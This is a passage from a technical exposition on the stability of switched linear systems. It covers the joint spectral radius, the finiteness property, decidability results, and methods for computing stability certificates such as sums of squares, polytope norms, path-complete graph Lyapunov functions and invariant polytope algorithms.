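The next pattern has length 13 and improves on the last row by less than one part in a billion. No repeated pattern reaches the limit.

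Dividing both matrices by their joint spectral radius makes ρ equal to 1. Every periodic switching signal then drives every state to zero, because every finite product has spectral radius below 1. But the system is not strictly stable. The two shears share no invariant line, so the pair has a Barabanov norm, and some switching signal keeps the length of a nonzero state constant in that norm forever. Such a signal cannot be periodic. Both searches therefore run forever on this pair. Simulation would not reveal the difference between this signal and the repeated eight-step pattern, because the state takes about a billion steps to halve under that pattern.

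By the Berger–Wang theorem, this can only happen at ρ = 1 exactly. As soon as ρ exceeds 1, some periodic signal diverges too.

The exceptional values of α are rare. Ian Morris and Nikita Sidorov showed in 2013 that each rational proportion strictly between 0 and ½ is best for a whole interval of α, and that irrational proportions are best only for a set of α with Hausdorff dimension zero. (Hausdorff dimension measures size even for sets that have zero length.) A randomly chosen α therefore almost surely gives a pair with the finiteness property. But the rational numbers also have dimension zero, so this result doesn't settle whether any exceptional α is rational.

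### No finite list of inequalities

A real 2 × 2 matrix is strictly stable exactly when its determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of its trace is below 1 plus the determinant. Victor Kozyakin proved in 1990 that no similar test exists for switched systems. For any fixed number of modes and any fixed dimension, both at least 2, the strictly stable systems do not form a semialgebraic set, meaning no finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in the matrix entries describes them.

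To see why with the shears, suppose we multiply both modes by s. The pair is then strictly stable exactly when s < 1/ρ(α), where ρ(α) is the joint spectral radius of U and αV. If finitely many polynomial conditions described the stable pairs, the boundary curve s = 1/ρ(α) would consist of finitely many algebraic arcs. But on an interval where the best pattern has length t and contains m copies of V, ρ(α) equals a constant times α^(m/t). There are infinitely many such intervals, each with its own exponent, and a single algebraic arc can follow only one of these power laws, so finitely many arcs cannot form the whole curve.

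This doesn't make strict stability undecidable, because an algorithm may test more inequalities for some inputs than for others. But it does limit certificates, because if every stable pair in a given dimension had a certificate below some fixed size, the existence of that certificate could be written as a finite list of polynomial conditions. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2015) uses this connection, among other arguments, to show that no fixed size is enough for several common kinds of certificate.

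### Rational matrices

An algorithm receives rational matrices, and no known counterexample is known to be rational. Finiteness may therefore still hold for every input that matters here. Jungers and Blondel proved that if every pair of binary matrices (those with entries 0 and 1) has the finiteness property, then so does every finite set of rational matrices without negative entries. The converse is immediate, since binary matrices are themselves rational and nonnegative. They turn any nonnegative rational set into a binary pair in three steps:

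- Multiply all the matrices by a common denominator. This makes the entries integers and multiplies ρ by the same number.
- Replace each node of the token network used in the NP-hardness proof with M copies, where M is the largest entry. An entry k says that one token becomes k tokens at some node. In the new network, the token instead sends one token to each of k copies of that node. The totals stay the same, but every entry is now 0 or 1.
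- Reduce m modes to two by placing the state in one of 2m − 1 cells in a row. One new mode moves the state forward by one cell. The other moves it back by m − 1 cells and applies an old mode that depends on the cell. Starting from the middle cell, i − 1 forward moves, one backward move and m − i more forward moves apply Aᵢ and return the state to the middle.

In the last stage of the reduction, each step of the old system takes m steps of the new one, so ρ becomes ρ^(1/m). If entries of −1 are also allowed, the same reduction covers all rational matrices. The original set is strictly stable exactly when the new pair's ρ is below a certain number, which is usually not 1. The quick cycle test for binary matrices doesn't help because it only compares ρ with 1.

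Blondel, Jungers and Vladimir Protasov conjectured that every pair of binary matrices has the finiteness property. If they are right, strict stability is decidable for nonnegative rational matrices, even though it is undecidable whether ρ ≤ 1. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) also records their conjecture that every pair of matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 has the property, which would make strict stability decidable for all rational matrices.

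Jungers and Blondel checked all 120 pairs of different 2 × 2 binary matrices. In most of them simple comparisons settle the matter, for example when no entry of one matrix exceeds the corresponding entry of the other. Among the rest are the running pair at s = 1 and these three:

| Pair | Best pattern | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1 0; 1 0), B = (1 1; 0 1) | BBA | 3^(1/3) ≈ 1.442 |
| A = (0 1; 1 0), B = (1 1; 0 1) | BBBA | ((3 + √13)/2)^(1/4) ≈ 1.348 |
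| A = (0 1; 0 0), B = (1 0; 1 1) | BBBBA | 4^(1/5) ≈ 1.320 |

For the pair in the top row, Jungers and Blondel give BBBA and the value √2, but BBA grows faster. This error doesn't affect the finiteness property. *The finiteness conjecture for 3 × 3 binary matrices* extends the result by one dimension with a computer-assisted proof.

These small cases are weak evidence. In their experiments on binary matrices, Jungers and Blondel found only very short optimal patterns and did not rule out a length bound linear in the dimension. But their reduction shows that no computable bound exists, because a computable bound for binary pairs would carry over to all sets of nonnegative rational matrices, which have none. Some binary pairs must therefore have either extremely long optimal patterns or none, and experiments on small matrices cannot determine which.

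Vuong Bui conjectures the opposite in *Growth of bilinear maps III* (2022), that no algorithm can decide whether ρ ≥ 1. Because a system is strictly stable exactly when ρ < 1, this would make strict stability undecidable. It would also imply that some finite set of rational matrices lacks the finiteness property, as does some pair of matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. A rational counterexample to finiteness would not by itself prove the conjecture. The two searches would fail on it only if ρ were exactly 1 after some rational rescaling, and even then a different algorithm might succeed.

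Several old decidability questions were resolved in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution. The proof that mortality is undecidable for 2 × 2 integer matrices appeared in November. Bui's conjecture and the conjecture on binary pairs still seemed to be open in early December.

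## Stability certificates and how tightly they bound the growth rate

An engineer with one particular set of modes does not need an algorithm that works for every set. Lower and upper bounds on ρ are enough if both fall on the same side of 1. A product of modes gives a lower bound, because the system can repeat that product forever and grow at its rate. A certificate gives an upper bound. It is a function V that measures the size of the state and that no mode increases by more than a known factor. Control engineers call V a Lyapunov function. As we saw, there is always a norm whose bound is as close to ρ as we like, but a computer can only search a family of functions that it can write down, so the tightness of the bound depends on the family.

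### One quadratic function

The simplest family consists of the functions V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive definite, whose level sets are ellipsoids. The mode Aᵢ stretches √V by a factor of at most r exactly when

r²P − AᵢᵀPAᵢ ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means that the symmetric matrix on the left has no negative eigenvalue. If one P satisfies this for every mode, then ρ ≤ r. For a fixed r the conditions are linear in the entries of P, so finding P is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. Repeatedly halving an interval then finds the smallest possible r, which we can call r₂. For m modes of dimension n,

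ρ ≤ r₂ ≤ √min(m, n) · ρ.

The part with m has a short proof, close to one that *Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares* (Parrilo and Jadbabaie, 2007) gives for a larger family. We choose β above mρ² and let V(x) be the sum of ‖Qx‖²/βᵗ over all products Q of every length t, in the Euclidean norm. There are mᵗ products of length t, and none lengthens x by more than a factor of N(t), so the sum converges. Replacing x by Aᵢx turns products of length t into products of length t + 1, so V(Aᵢx) ≤ βV(x). Since V is quadratic, r₂ is at most √β, and we can choose √β as close to √m · ρ as we like. For the part with n, Fritz John proved that every symmetric convex body in n dimensions lies between some ellipsoid and the same ellipsoid enlarged √n times. If we replace the unit ball of a nearly optimal norm by that ellipsoid, we lose at most a factor of √n. Ando and Shih showed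 that neither factor can be improved.

Their example of the worst case is the pair

C₁ = γ · (1 0; 1 0) and C₂ = γ · (0 1; 0 −1).

At γ = 1, C₁ sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁) and C₂ sends it to (x₂, −x₂). All products then have entries 0, 1 or −1, so they are bounded, and C₁ has the eigenvalue 1. Therefore ρ = γ, and the pair is strictly stable for every γ below 1. Suppose, still at γ = 1, that a common quadratic V(x) = px₁² + 2qx₁x₂ + sx₂² grows by a factor of at most r² under each mode. Because C₁ takes (1, 0) to (1, 1), we need p + 2q + s ≤ r²p. Because C₂ takes (0, 1) to (1, −1), we need p − 2q + s ≤ r²s. Adding the two gives 2(p + s) ≤ r²(p + s), so r is at least √2. A common quadratic can therefore prove stability only for γ below 1/√2, about 0.707, even though the system is stable for every γ below 1.

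The running pair at s = 1 has the same quadratic bound as C₁ and C₂, √2, and one of its modes is C₁. The bound is exact for the running pair, where the Euclidean norm attains it, but 41 per cent too high for C₁ and C₂.

We can also look for a quadratic that shrinks under all products of length t instead of under single modes. *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions* (Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues, 2011) reports that this gives the bound 2^(1/(2t)) · γ for C₁ and C₂, which is not exact for any t. Certifying stability at γ = 0.99 takes products of length 35. There are 34 billion of these, but nearly all are duplicates, so a program that removes duplicates has far fewer to check.

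### Polytopes and polynomials

A different norm, the maximum norm, certifies stability for every γ below 1. It takes the largest absolute coordinate of a vector, so its unit ball is the square with corners (±1, ±1). At γ = 1 each mode sends every corner to a corner, and for γ below 1 it sends every corner inside the square. Since the modes are linear, they send the rest of the square inside too.

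A polytope norm is a norm whose unit ball is a polytope, a body with flat faces, such as a square. Every strictly stable system has a polytope norm that certifies its stability, though the polytope may need many faces. The right polytope depends on the modes, and for the pair of modes in the running example, the square gives a poor bound on the growth rate.

For C₁ and C₂, the maximum norm is a Barabanov norm, so it also gives the matching lower bound. Kozyakin describes an algorithm that gets both bounds from norms, without computing eigenvalues of matrix products. For the current norm, it finds the largest factor r⁺ by which any mode stretches any state, and the largest factor r⁻ such that, for each state, some mode stretches it by at least r⁻. The joint spectral radius ρ lies between r⁻ and r⁺. The algorithm then replaces ‖x‖ by the larger of ‖x‖ and the largest ‖Aᵢx‖/g, where g is an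 average of r⁻ and r⁺, and repeats. For irreducible sets, both bounds converge to ρ. For C₁ and C₂ at γ = 1, the first round starting from the Euclidean norm gives r⁻ = 1 and r⁺ = √2.

Another way to enlarge the family is to let V be a polynomial of higher even degree D, with all its terms of that degree. If V is positive away from zero and V(Aᵢx) ≤ r^D · V(x) for every mode, then ρ ≤ r. Unfortunately, it is NP-hard to test whether a polynomial is positive even at degree 4, as Ahmadi and Jungers point out. Parrilo and Jadbabaie therefore require V and each r^D · V(x) − V(Aᵢx) to be sums of squares of polynomials. A sum of squares is visibly nonnegative, and searching for one is again a semidefinite program. One of their examples is

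2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

It isn't obvious that the left side is never negative, but anyone can multiply out the right side.

For C₁ and C₂ degree 4 is enough. Parrilo and Jadbabaie take

V(x) = (x₁² − x₂²)² + ε(x₁² + x₂²)²

with a small positive ε. At γ = 1,

(1 + ε)V(x) − V(C₁x) = (x₂² − x₁² + ε(x₁² + x₂²))²,

and the same holds for C₂ with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. So ρ is at most (1 + ε)^(1/4), which tends to 1 with ε. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.04 is small enough. The level sets of this V bulge out along the two diagonals and are not convex, so V does not come from any norm.

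Replacing ‖Qx‖² by ‖Qx‖^D in the sum that proved the bound √m · ρ shows that the degree-D sum-of-squares bound is at most m^(1/D) · ρ. For two modes this is the same guarantee as Kronecker lifting with k = D, and Parrilo and Jadbabaie prove that their bound is never worse than the one from lifting. On three random 4 × 4 matrices, sums of squares gave upper bounds of 9.761 at degree 2 and 8.92 at degree 4, while lifting gave 12.519 and 9.887. A product of two modes shows that ρ is at least 8.915 for these matrices.

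The drawback is that the semidefinite program can become very large. Parrilo and Jadbabaie estimate that the amount of computation grows like n^(3D), where n is the dimension and D is the degree, so doubling the dimension at degree 4 multiplies it by about 4,000. They call the estimate coarse because it ignores structure that a specialised solver could use.

### Several quadratics linked by a graph

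A third approach keeps the functions quadratic but uses several of them. Draw a graph with a quadratic function Vₐ at each node a, and label each arrow with a mode. An arrow from a to b with label i stands for the inequality

V_b(Aᵢx) ≤ r² · Vₐ(x) for all x.

Ahmadi and colleagues call the graph path-complete if, for every finite sequence of modes, some path through the graph has those labels in that order. If the graph is path-complete, the inequalities imply ρ ≤ r. Any product of t modes has a matching path, and chaining the inequalities along it shows that the last node's function at the final state is at most r²ᵗ times the first node's function at the initial state. There are finitely many functions, and each lies between two positive constant multiples of the squared Euclidean length, so the product's norm is at most a constant times rᵗ. The t-th root of that constant tends to 1 as t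 grows, which gives ρ ≤ r.

For C₁ and C₂, two nodes are enough. Let the node stand for the mode that acts next: all arrows that leave node 1 carry label 1, all arrows that leave node 2 carry label 2, and from each node there is one arrow to itself and one to the other. The graph is path-complete because we can always move to the node of the next mode in the sequence. Ahmadi and colleagues use functions of the form

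V₁(x) = ax₁² + bx₂² and V₂(x) = bx₁² + ax₂².

At γ = 1, C₁ turns x into (x₁, x₁), where both functions equal (a + b)x₁². This is at most r²V₁(x) if a + b ≤ r²a. The two inequalities for C₂ lead to the same condition. So r² can be as low as 1 + b/a, which approaches 1 as b/a shrinks to 0. The certificate works because C₁ erases the second coordinate and C₂ erases the first, so if we know which mode is next, we can give almost no weight to the coordinate it will erase.

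| Certificate | Running pair at s = 1 (ρ ≈ 1.414) | C₁, C₂ at γ = 1 (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One quadratic | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| One quadratic for all products of length 2 | 1.414 | 1.189 |
| Sum of squares, degree 4 | 1.414 | 1 |
| Maximum norm | 2 | 1 |
| Two quadratics on the graph above | 1.414 | 1 |

Ahmadi and colleagues give a less obvious path-complete graph, which proves stability with a single quadratic that shrinks under A₁, A₂A₁ and A₂A₂, with no condition on A₁A₂. This works because any switching signal can be split into these blocks. Each use of mode 1 is followed by a run of mode 2, which may be empty. If the run has even length, we cut it into pairs, and if it has odd length, we first join its first step to the mode 1 before it. Incomplete blocks at the two ends affect only the constant. On one 2 × 2 pair with ρ = 3.91738, this condition gave the exact value to solver precision.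 The two-node graph and a sum of squares of degree 4 need larger programs but gave looser bounds of 3.9224 and 3.9241.

A De Bruijn graph that records the next l − 1 modes has m^(l−1) nodes and gives a bound of at most n^(1/(2l)) · ρ. With two modes, guaranteeing an error below 10 per cent takes 8 quadratics in the plane and 4,096 in ten dimensions.

Computed bounds are usually much tighter than the guarantees. Ahmadi and colleagues tested a pair of 20 × 20 matrices from a problem about counting words without overlapping repetitions, and a three-node graph gave ρ to machine precision in about a second on a 2.5 GHz computer. A pair of 9 × 9 matrices that describe the smoothness of a wavelet was harder. Its ρ is at least 0.0973017, and one quadratic gave an upper bound of 0.0974725 in 0.15 seconds. A De Bruijn graph with 64 nodes lowered the upper bound to 0.0973069 in 9.7 seconds, and a specially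 designed graph with nine nodes gave 0.0973068 in 3.7 seconds.

### Refining the graph automatically

Ninite and Jungers automated the design of the graph in July 2026. Their algorithm starts from a small path-complete graph, finds the smallest r for it, and then identifies the tight inequalities, which hold with equality in some direction. Only these prevent r from being smaller.

If at most one tight arrow leaves each node, following tight arrows leads either to a dead end or around a cycle. A cycle of k arrows, taken by itself, allows any r above the k-th root of the spectral radius of its product, and that root is a lower bound on ρ. The bound r therefore equals the root for one of the cycles. Since r is also an upper bound on ρ, it equals ρ, and that cycle gives a worst switching pattern. The test can miss an exact bound. With one node and the Euclidean norm, for example, the bound for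 the running pair is exact, but both arrows are tight.

If some node has several tight outgoing arrows, the algorithm picks a node with the most and splits it into copies, one for each node that its outgoing arrows lead to. Each copy keeps all the incoming arrows but only the outgoing arrows to its own successor. The graph stays path-complete because any path through the old node can instead use the copy that leads to the path's next node. The bound cannot get worse, since every copy can use the old node's quadratic. Ninite and Jungers also prove that splitting a node with at most one tight outgoing arrow never improves the bound, so the algorithm can skip such nodes.

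They compared the method with De Bruijn graphs on 500 random systems of six 2 × 2 modes. The refined graph was never larger than the De Bruijn graph that reached the same accuracy, and it was smaller in 46 cases. In the other 454 a small graph was good enough and there was little to gain. In one system the refined graph had 36 nodes and the De Bruijn graph 7,776, and the longest De Bruijn computation took 2,165 seconds where the new method took 10.5. On four further systems, chosen because they were difficult, De Bruijn graphs did not catch up within 30 minutes:

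| Modes | Refined graph: bound | Refined graph: nodes | De Bruijn graph: bound | De Bruijn graph: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82388 | 25 | 1.82476 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 2.31039 | 26 | 2.31065 | 1,296 |
| 8 | 2.09257 | 29 | 2.09288 | 512 |
| 10 | 2.56350 | 73 | 2.58689 | 1,000 |

The new method needed at most 40 seconds for each. Ninite and Jungers do not prove that it always stops or that its bounds converge to ρ. The exactness test can never succeed for the two scaled shears at α*, because success would produce a repeated pattern that attains ρ, and no such pattern exists for that pair.

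### Branch-and-bound

Gustaf Gripenberg's branch-and-bound algorithm (1996) bounds ρ from both sides by examining products, most of which it discards early. *Improved invariant polytope algorithm and applications* (Mejstrik, 2018) explains it with an example. The user chooses an accuracy δ below 1, and b denotes the best lower bound found so far. The algorithm extends products by one mode at a time and drops every product Q of length k for which ‖Q‖^(1/k) is below b/δ. When no products remain, every long product is a chain of dropped pieces with a short remainder, so its norm grows by an average factor of at most b/δ per step. Therefore b ≤ ρ ≤ b/δ.

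Mejstrik's example uses the pair A = (0 0; 1 1) and B = (1 1; 0 1), with δ = 0.95 and the Euclidean norm. This is the binary pair from the previous section whose best pattern is BBA, with the matrices transposed and the coordinates swapped.

- At length 1 both modes have spectral radius 1, and their norms are 1.414 and 1.618. Both stay.
- At length 2, AB has spectral radius 2, which raises b to 1.414 and the threshold to 1.489. The algorithm drops AA and BA and keeps AB and BB.
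- At length 3, ABB has spectral radius 3, which raises b to 1.442 and the threshold to 1.518. All four remaining products fall below it.

After ten products, we know that ρ is between 1.442 and 1.518. The largest norm per step among the dropped pieces is 1.489, for BBB, so 1.489 is also an upper bound. Mejstrik prints 1.47, which is too low for this argument. The algorithm stops for every δ below 1, but Mejstrik reports that in applications the number of products usually becomes too large once δ exceeds 0.95.

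### Growing a polytope from the worst pattern

We need an extremal norm to get the exact value. In several papers from 2013 on, Nicola Guglielmi and Vladimir Protasov developed the invariant polytope algorithm to build one from a guess at the worst switching pattern.

1. Find a product with the highest growth rate per step among those within reach, and divide all modes by that rate. It remains to prove that the scaled modes have ρ ≤ 1.
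2. Take a leading eigenvector of the product, one that belongs to its largest eigenvalue, and all the states that it passes through during one round of the pattern. These are the first corners.
3. Apply every scaled mode to every corner. If the image lies outside the polytope that the corners span, make it a new corner.
4. Stop when no image lies outside. The polytope is then the unit ball of a norm that no scaled mode increases, and the guess was right.

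In Mejstrik's example, the guess is BBA with rate 3^(1/3). The eigenvector (2, 1) passes through (0, 2.080) and (1.442, 1.442) before it returns. Because the matrices have no negative entries, the region can include every nonnegative state whose coordinates are both no larger than those of some point in the polytope. Applying B to (2, 1) gives (2.080, 0.693), which is outside the region because its first coordinate exceeds 2. This point becomes the fourth corner. All other images fall inside, and the closest is 96 per cent of the way to the boundary. The polytope with these four corners therefore proves that ρ is exactly 3^(1/3), whereas branch-and-bound gave only an interval.

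The algorithm cannot stop if the guess is wrong, because some scaled trajectory then grows without limit. Good guesses can be hard to find. Mejstrik found that even random pairs of 2 × 2 matrices quite often have optimal products with more than 30 factors. In nearly all of Mejstrik's tests, a variant of Gripenberg's search found an optimal product while keeping only the products with the largest and smallest norms at each length.

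The algorithm may never stop, even when the guess is correct. Mejstrik and Reif (2023), in *A Hybrid Approach to Joint Spectral Radius Computation*, restate that for an irreducible set and a single starting product, it stops exactly when there is only one optimal product, apart from shifts and repetitions, all others fall short of its rate by a fixed margin, and it has a single simple leading eigenvalue. (A pair of complex conjugate eigenvalues counts as one.) The pair (1 0; 0 −1) and (0 1; ½ 0) has joint spectral radius 1 but violates the last condition, since the first matrix has the leading eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the algorithm runs for ever. Mejstrik and Reif's hybrid method treats all powers of the first matrix as one branch of a search tree, so it only has to check the products in which the second matrix is applied after those powers. Each of these products sends the corners of the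 polytope (±1, 0) and (0, ±¾) at most three quarters of the way from the origin to the boundary, which proves that the joint spectral radius is 1.

When the leading eigenvalue is complex, the natural corners are ellipses instead of points, and *Elliptic polytopes and invariant norms of linear operators* (2021) extends the construction to this case. According to *Invariant polytopes of linear operators with applications to regularity of wavelets* (2015), the original algorithm found the exact value for the vast majority of sets in dimensions up to 20. Mejstrik's version is about three times as fast and works for most sets up to dimension 25, or up to dimension 3,000 if the matrices have no negative entries. With a hundred or more modes, the original algorithm would probably never reach its third round.

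Proving stability doesn't require the exact value of ρ. If we shrink the modes by a small margin more than the guess requires, the algorithm stops whenever the guess is within that margin of ρ, even when there are many optimal products or none. Mejstrik recommends this for high dimensions, with a margin of about 3 per cent.

### How large a certificate may have to be

Every strictly stable system has a certificate in each family if we allow a high enough degree or enough faces or quadratics. But Ahmadi and Jungers proved that for every number d, some strictly stable pair of 2 × 2 matrices has no certificate that is a polynomial of degree up to d, a polytope norm with up to d faces, or the maximum or minimum of up to d quadratics.

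One of their families, from Lagarias and Wang, shows the mechanism. The first mode sends (1, 0) to (0, αᵏ) and erases the second coordinate. The second mode rotates the state by 90/k degrees and divides its length by α, where α is slightly above 1. Applying the first mode once and then the second k times returns (1, 0) to itself, so ρ is at least 1. For a suitable α it is exactly 1, and every product of length up to k has spectral radius below 1. But Ahmadi and Jungers prove that if ρ = 1 and some certificate of size d never increases, then some optimal product is no longer than a bound that depends only on d, the dimension and the number of modes. For large k the optimal product here exceeds that bound, so no certificate of size d exists. Slightly shrunken copies of the pair are strictly stable, but they cannot all have certificates of size d, because those certificates would have a limit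 that works at ρ = 1.

The shrinking has to be very slight, because with the factor 1 − 1/k in Ahmadi and Jungers's theorem, the Euclidean norm already proves stability for large k if α is in the middle of its range. Their experiment uses 1 − 1/(1000k). At k = 7, proving stability took a polynomial of degree 24, and for larger k the solver was no longer accurate enough.

Ahmadi and Jungers also state that no algorithm can compute a sufficient degree from the matrices of a strictly stable system. This claim would settle the open question from the previous section. Given such a degree, we could decide whether a polynomial certificate of that degree exists, and so whether ρ < 1. But their argument relies on the undecidability of "ρ ≤ 1", and it rules out only a computable degree that is sufficient for a set of matrices and all its scaled-down copies at once.

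In principle, a known stability margin determines a degree at which a certificate must exist. If two modes have ρ ≤ 0.99, a sum-of-squares certificate of degree 70 exists in any dimension, because 2^(1/70) · 0.99 is below 1. The pair at k = 7 has a margin of only 1/7000, so the same formula guarantees a certificate only at degree 4,852.

When the dimension can grow, the hardness proof implies a limit on every kind of stability certificate. The proof builds a switched system from each logical formula, and the system is strictly stable exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If every strictly stable system had a polynomial-size certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists believe is false. When a system of this type is unstable, a satisfying assignment is a short proof of its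 instability.

### Finding a certificate and checking one

Checking is much easier than finding. Take C₁ and C₂ at γ = 0.99, with V₁(x) = 50x₁² + x₂² and V₂(x) = x₁² + 50x₂². All four inequalities reduce to

0.9801 × (50 + 1) = 49.9851 < 50,

and this line of arithmetic proves stability under every switching signal. For a general quadratic certificate, the checker computes a few determinants for each inequality. For a polytope norm it needs, for each mode and corner, a list of coefficients that writes the image as a combination of corners, and it confirms that their absolute values add up to less than 1. For a sum of squares it multiplies out the squares. If the entries are rational, all of this is possible in exact arithmetic and in time polynomial in the size of the certificate. Whoever does the checking need not trust the program that found the certificate, or even know how it works. Neural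 certificates rely on the same division of labour, with a trained network as the source of the candidate.

The search for a certificate has no comparable guarantee. Solving one semidefinite program takes polynomial time, but nobody can say in general which degree or graph will succeed, and failing to find a certificate at one size doesn't show that the system is unstable.

A certificate based on a graph also requires checking that the graph is path-complete. Ninite and Jungers note that deciding this for an arbitrary graph is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. In practice people avoid this check by choosing graphs that are evidently path-complete, such as those in which every node has an outgoing arrow for each mode, since any path can then be extended by any mode.

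Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their output alone is not a proof. At γ = 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ the pair C₁, C₂ diverges, but a program that tolerates violations of up to 10⁻⁸ would accept the maximum norm as a certificate, which a check in exact arithmetic would reject. To get a proof, one can require the inequalities to hold with some slack, round the entries of P to nearby fractions, and check the rounded matrix exactly. The check succeeds if the slack is larger than the effect of the rounding.

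The same difficulty arises when the invariant polytope algorithm is used to find the exact value of ρ, because some images then lie exactly on the boundary of the polytope. Mejstrik and Reif warn that it may be impossible to determine in floating-point arithmetic whether such a point is inside. Mejstrik's program therefore adds a point as a new corner even if it seems to lie just inside, unless it is already one of the starting corners. This can slow the computation, but it is safer because wrongly leaving out a corner could invalidate the proof and adding an extra one cannot.

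## Matrix families and switching rules for which the question is easier

The hardness proofs use specially constructed matrices and allow every switching signal. Several assumptions about the modes or the signal make stability easy to decide, though some rarely hold for real controllers.

### When one mode is already the worst case

For symmetric, triangular or commuting modes, ρ is the largest spectral radius of any single mode. Repeating the mode with that spectral radius shows that ρ cannot be smaller, so only the upper bound needs a proof.

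A symmetric matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes by factors equal to its eigenvalues, so its Euclidean norm equals its spectral radius. If every mode is symmetric, the largest spectral radius among the modes, which is a lower bound on ρ, therefore equals the largest norm, which is an upper bound. Jungers gives the same argument for normal matrices, those with AᵀA = AAᵀ, which include rotations.

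If all modes are upper triangular, the joint spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of any diagonal entry. The diagonal entries are the modes' eigenvalues, so ρ is at least this large. To see that it is no larger, multiply the j-th coordinate of the state by cʲ, which multiplies the entry in row i and column j of each mode by c^(i−j). For large c, this makes the entries above the diagonal as small as we like and leaves the diagonal unchanged. The largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is an upper bound on ρ, is then barely above the largest absolute value on any diagonal. Since ρ doesn't depend on the coordinates, the result also holds when a single change of coordinates makes all the modes triangular.

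If the modes commute, we can sort any product of length t into A₁^(t₁) ⋯ Aₘ^(tₘ). For any r above the largest spectral radius, there is a constant C with ‖Aᵢᵗ‖ ≤ Crᵗ for every mode. The product therefore has norm at most Cᵐrᵗ, and taking t-th roots gives ρ ≤ r.

Computing the commutator AB − BA is a quick way to show that some pairs are not triangularisable. If A and B are both triangular, AB and BA have the same diagonal, so the commutator's only eigenvalue is 0. For the running pair at s = 1, the commutator is (1 −1; −1 −1), which has eigenvalues ±√2, so no change of coordinates makes both modes triangular.

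These assumptions are strong for real controllers. A machine with one actuator, x(t+1) = Fx(t) + bu(t), and two different linear controllers, u = K₁x and u = K₂x, has the modes A₁ = F + bK₁ and A₂ = F + bK₂. If the machine has at least two state variables and the actuator can steer it from any state to any other, the modes never commute. The modes differ by bk, where k = K₂ − K₁, so if they commuted, A₁bk would equal bkA₁. Since k is nonzero, A₁b would then be a multiple of b, and so would Fb = A₁b − bK₁b. But b cannot be an eigenvector of F, because the actuator could then push the state only along b.

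A similar argument, repeated one dimension at a time, shows that the two closed-loop matrices are simultaneously triangularisable only if they share all but one of their eigenvalues. For the Furuta pendulum, which has one motor and four state variables, three of the four eigenvalues would have to coincide. A designer could choose two linear controllers that meet this condition, but we can't expect a learned policy to meet it. Symmetry is also restrictive, because symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, while a closed loop that oscillates as it settles has some that are not real.

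### Whole numbers without minus signs

A nonzero matrix of nonnegative integers has an entry of at least 1, so the joint spectral radius ρ of a set of such matrices is either 0 or at least 1. Jungers shows how to decide in polynomial time whether ρ = 0, ρ = 1 or ρ > 1. The tests use the token networks from the NP-hardness proof, except that an entry k now turns one token into k tokens.

As we saw, ρ = 0 exactly when the combined network of all modes has no cycle. ρ > 1 exactly when some signal turns one token at some node into two or more at the same node. If such a signal exists, repeating it at least doubles the tokens at that node each time, so ρ > 1. Conversely, if ρ > 1, some product has an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1, and some power of that product has trace greater than n. One of that power's n diagonal entries is then above 1, and so at least 2 because the entries are whole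 numbers.

A token can return to its starting node doubled in two ways. A cycle may contain an arrow of weight 2 or more, which is easy to check. Otherwise the token splits, and its two copies take different routes under the same signal and meet again at the starting node. To find such a signal, we draw a graph whose nodes are pairs of network nodes, with an arrow from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if one mode can move a token from p to p′ and another from q to q′. We look for a cycle that passes through some (i, i) and some (p, q) with p ≠ q. For the running pair at s = 1, mode A₂ leads from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and A₁ leads back to (1, 1), so ρ > 1. The whole test takes at most about n⁵ operations.

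The shortest such cycle has at most n² arrows, so ρ > 1 implies ρ ≥ 2^(1/n²). The sets built from probabilistic automata have no computable gap of this kind.

When ρ = 1, the products are unbounded exactly when some signal can take a token from i back to i, from i to a different node j, and from j back to j. Each repetition then adds another token at j. A graph of triples finds such a signal, again in polynomial time, as a path from (i, i, j) to (i, j, j). Jungers proves that the largest norm grows like tᵏ for a whole number k of at most n − 1, and that k is also computable in polynomial time. The fastest growth need not come from a repeated pattern. With the modes

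(1 1 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 0) and (0 0 0; 0 1 1; 0 0 1),

every repeated pattern gives at most linear growth, but t/2 copies of one followed by t/2 copies of the other give an entry of t²/4.

This method is of little use for controllers. A strictly stable system with integer entries must have ρ = 0, so every state reaches exactly zero within n steps. Multiplying fractional entries by a common denominator doesn't help, because we would then have to compare ρ with that denominator instead of 1. The method is more useful for counting problems, such as those in coding and sensor networks that Jungers treats.

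Deciding whether ρ = 0 takes polynomial time for any finite set of rational n × n matrices, including those with negative entries. The algorithm starts with X₀ = I and computes Xₖ as the sum of AᵢᵀXₖ₋₁Aᵢ over all modes i. Then Xₙ is the sum of PᵀP over all products P of length n, so it is zero exactly when all these products are zero. Jungers proves that this happens exactly when ρ = 0.

### One mode of rank one

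A matrix B of rank one has the form uvᵀ, so it maps every state x to (vᵀx)u, a multiple of the fixed vector u. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2011) proved in *The finite-step realizability of the joint spectral radius* that a pair of matrices A and B has the finiteness property whenever B has rank one.

Their proof uses a Barabanov norm, but there is also a direct calculation. Call ℓ uses of A and one use of B a round. Since vᵀAˡu is just a number, a repeated pattern of rounds has a spectral radius equal to the product of the numbers |vᵀAˡu|, one for each round. Mixing different rounds never beats repeating the best one, as with the automata and restarts earlier. Therefore

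ρ = the larger of ρ(A) and the supremum of |vᵀAˡu|^(1/(ℓ+1)) over ℓ = 0, 1, 2, ….

For large ℓ these values cannot stay above ρ(A) by any fixed margin. So if no ℓ attains the supremum, A alone attains ρ.

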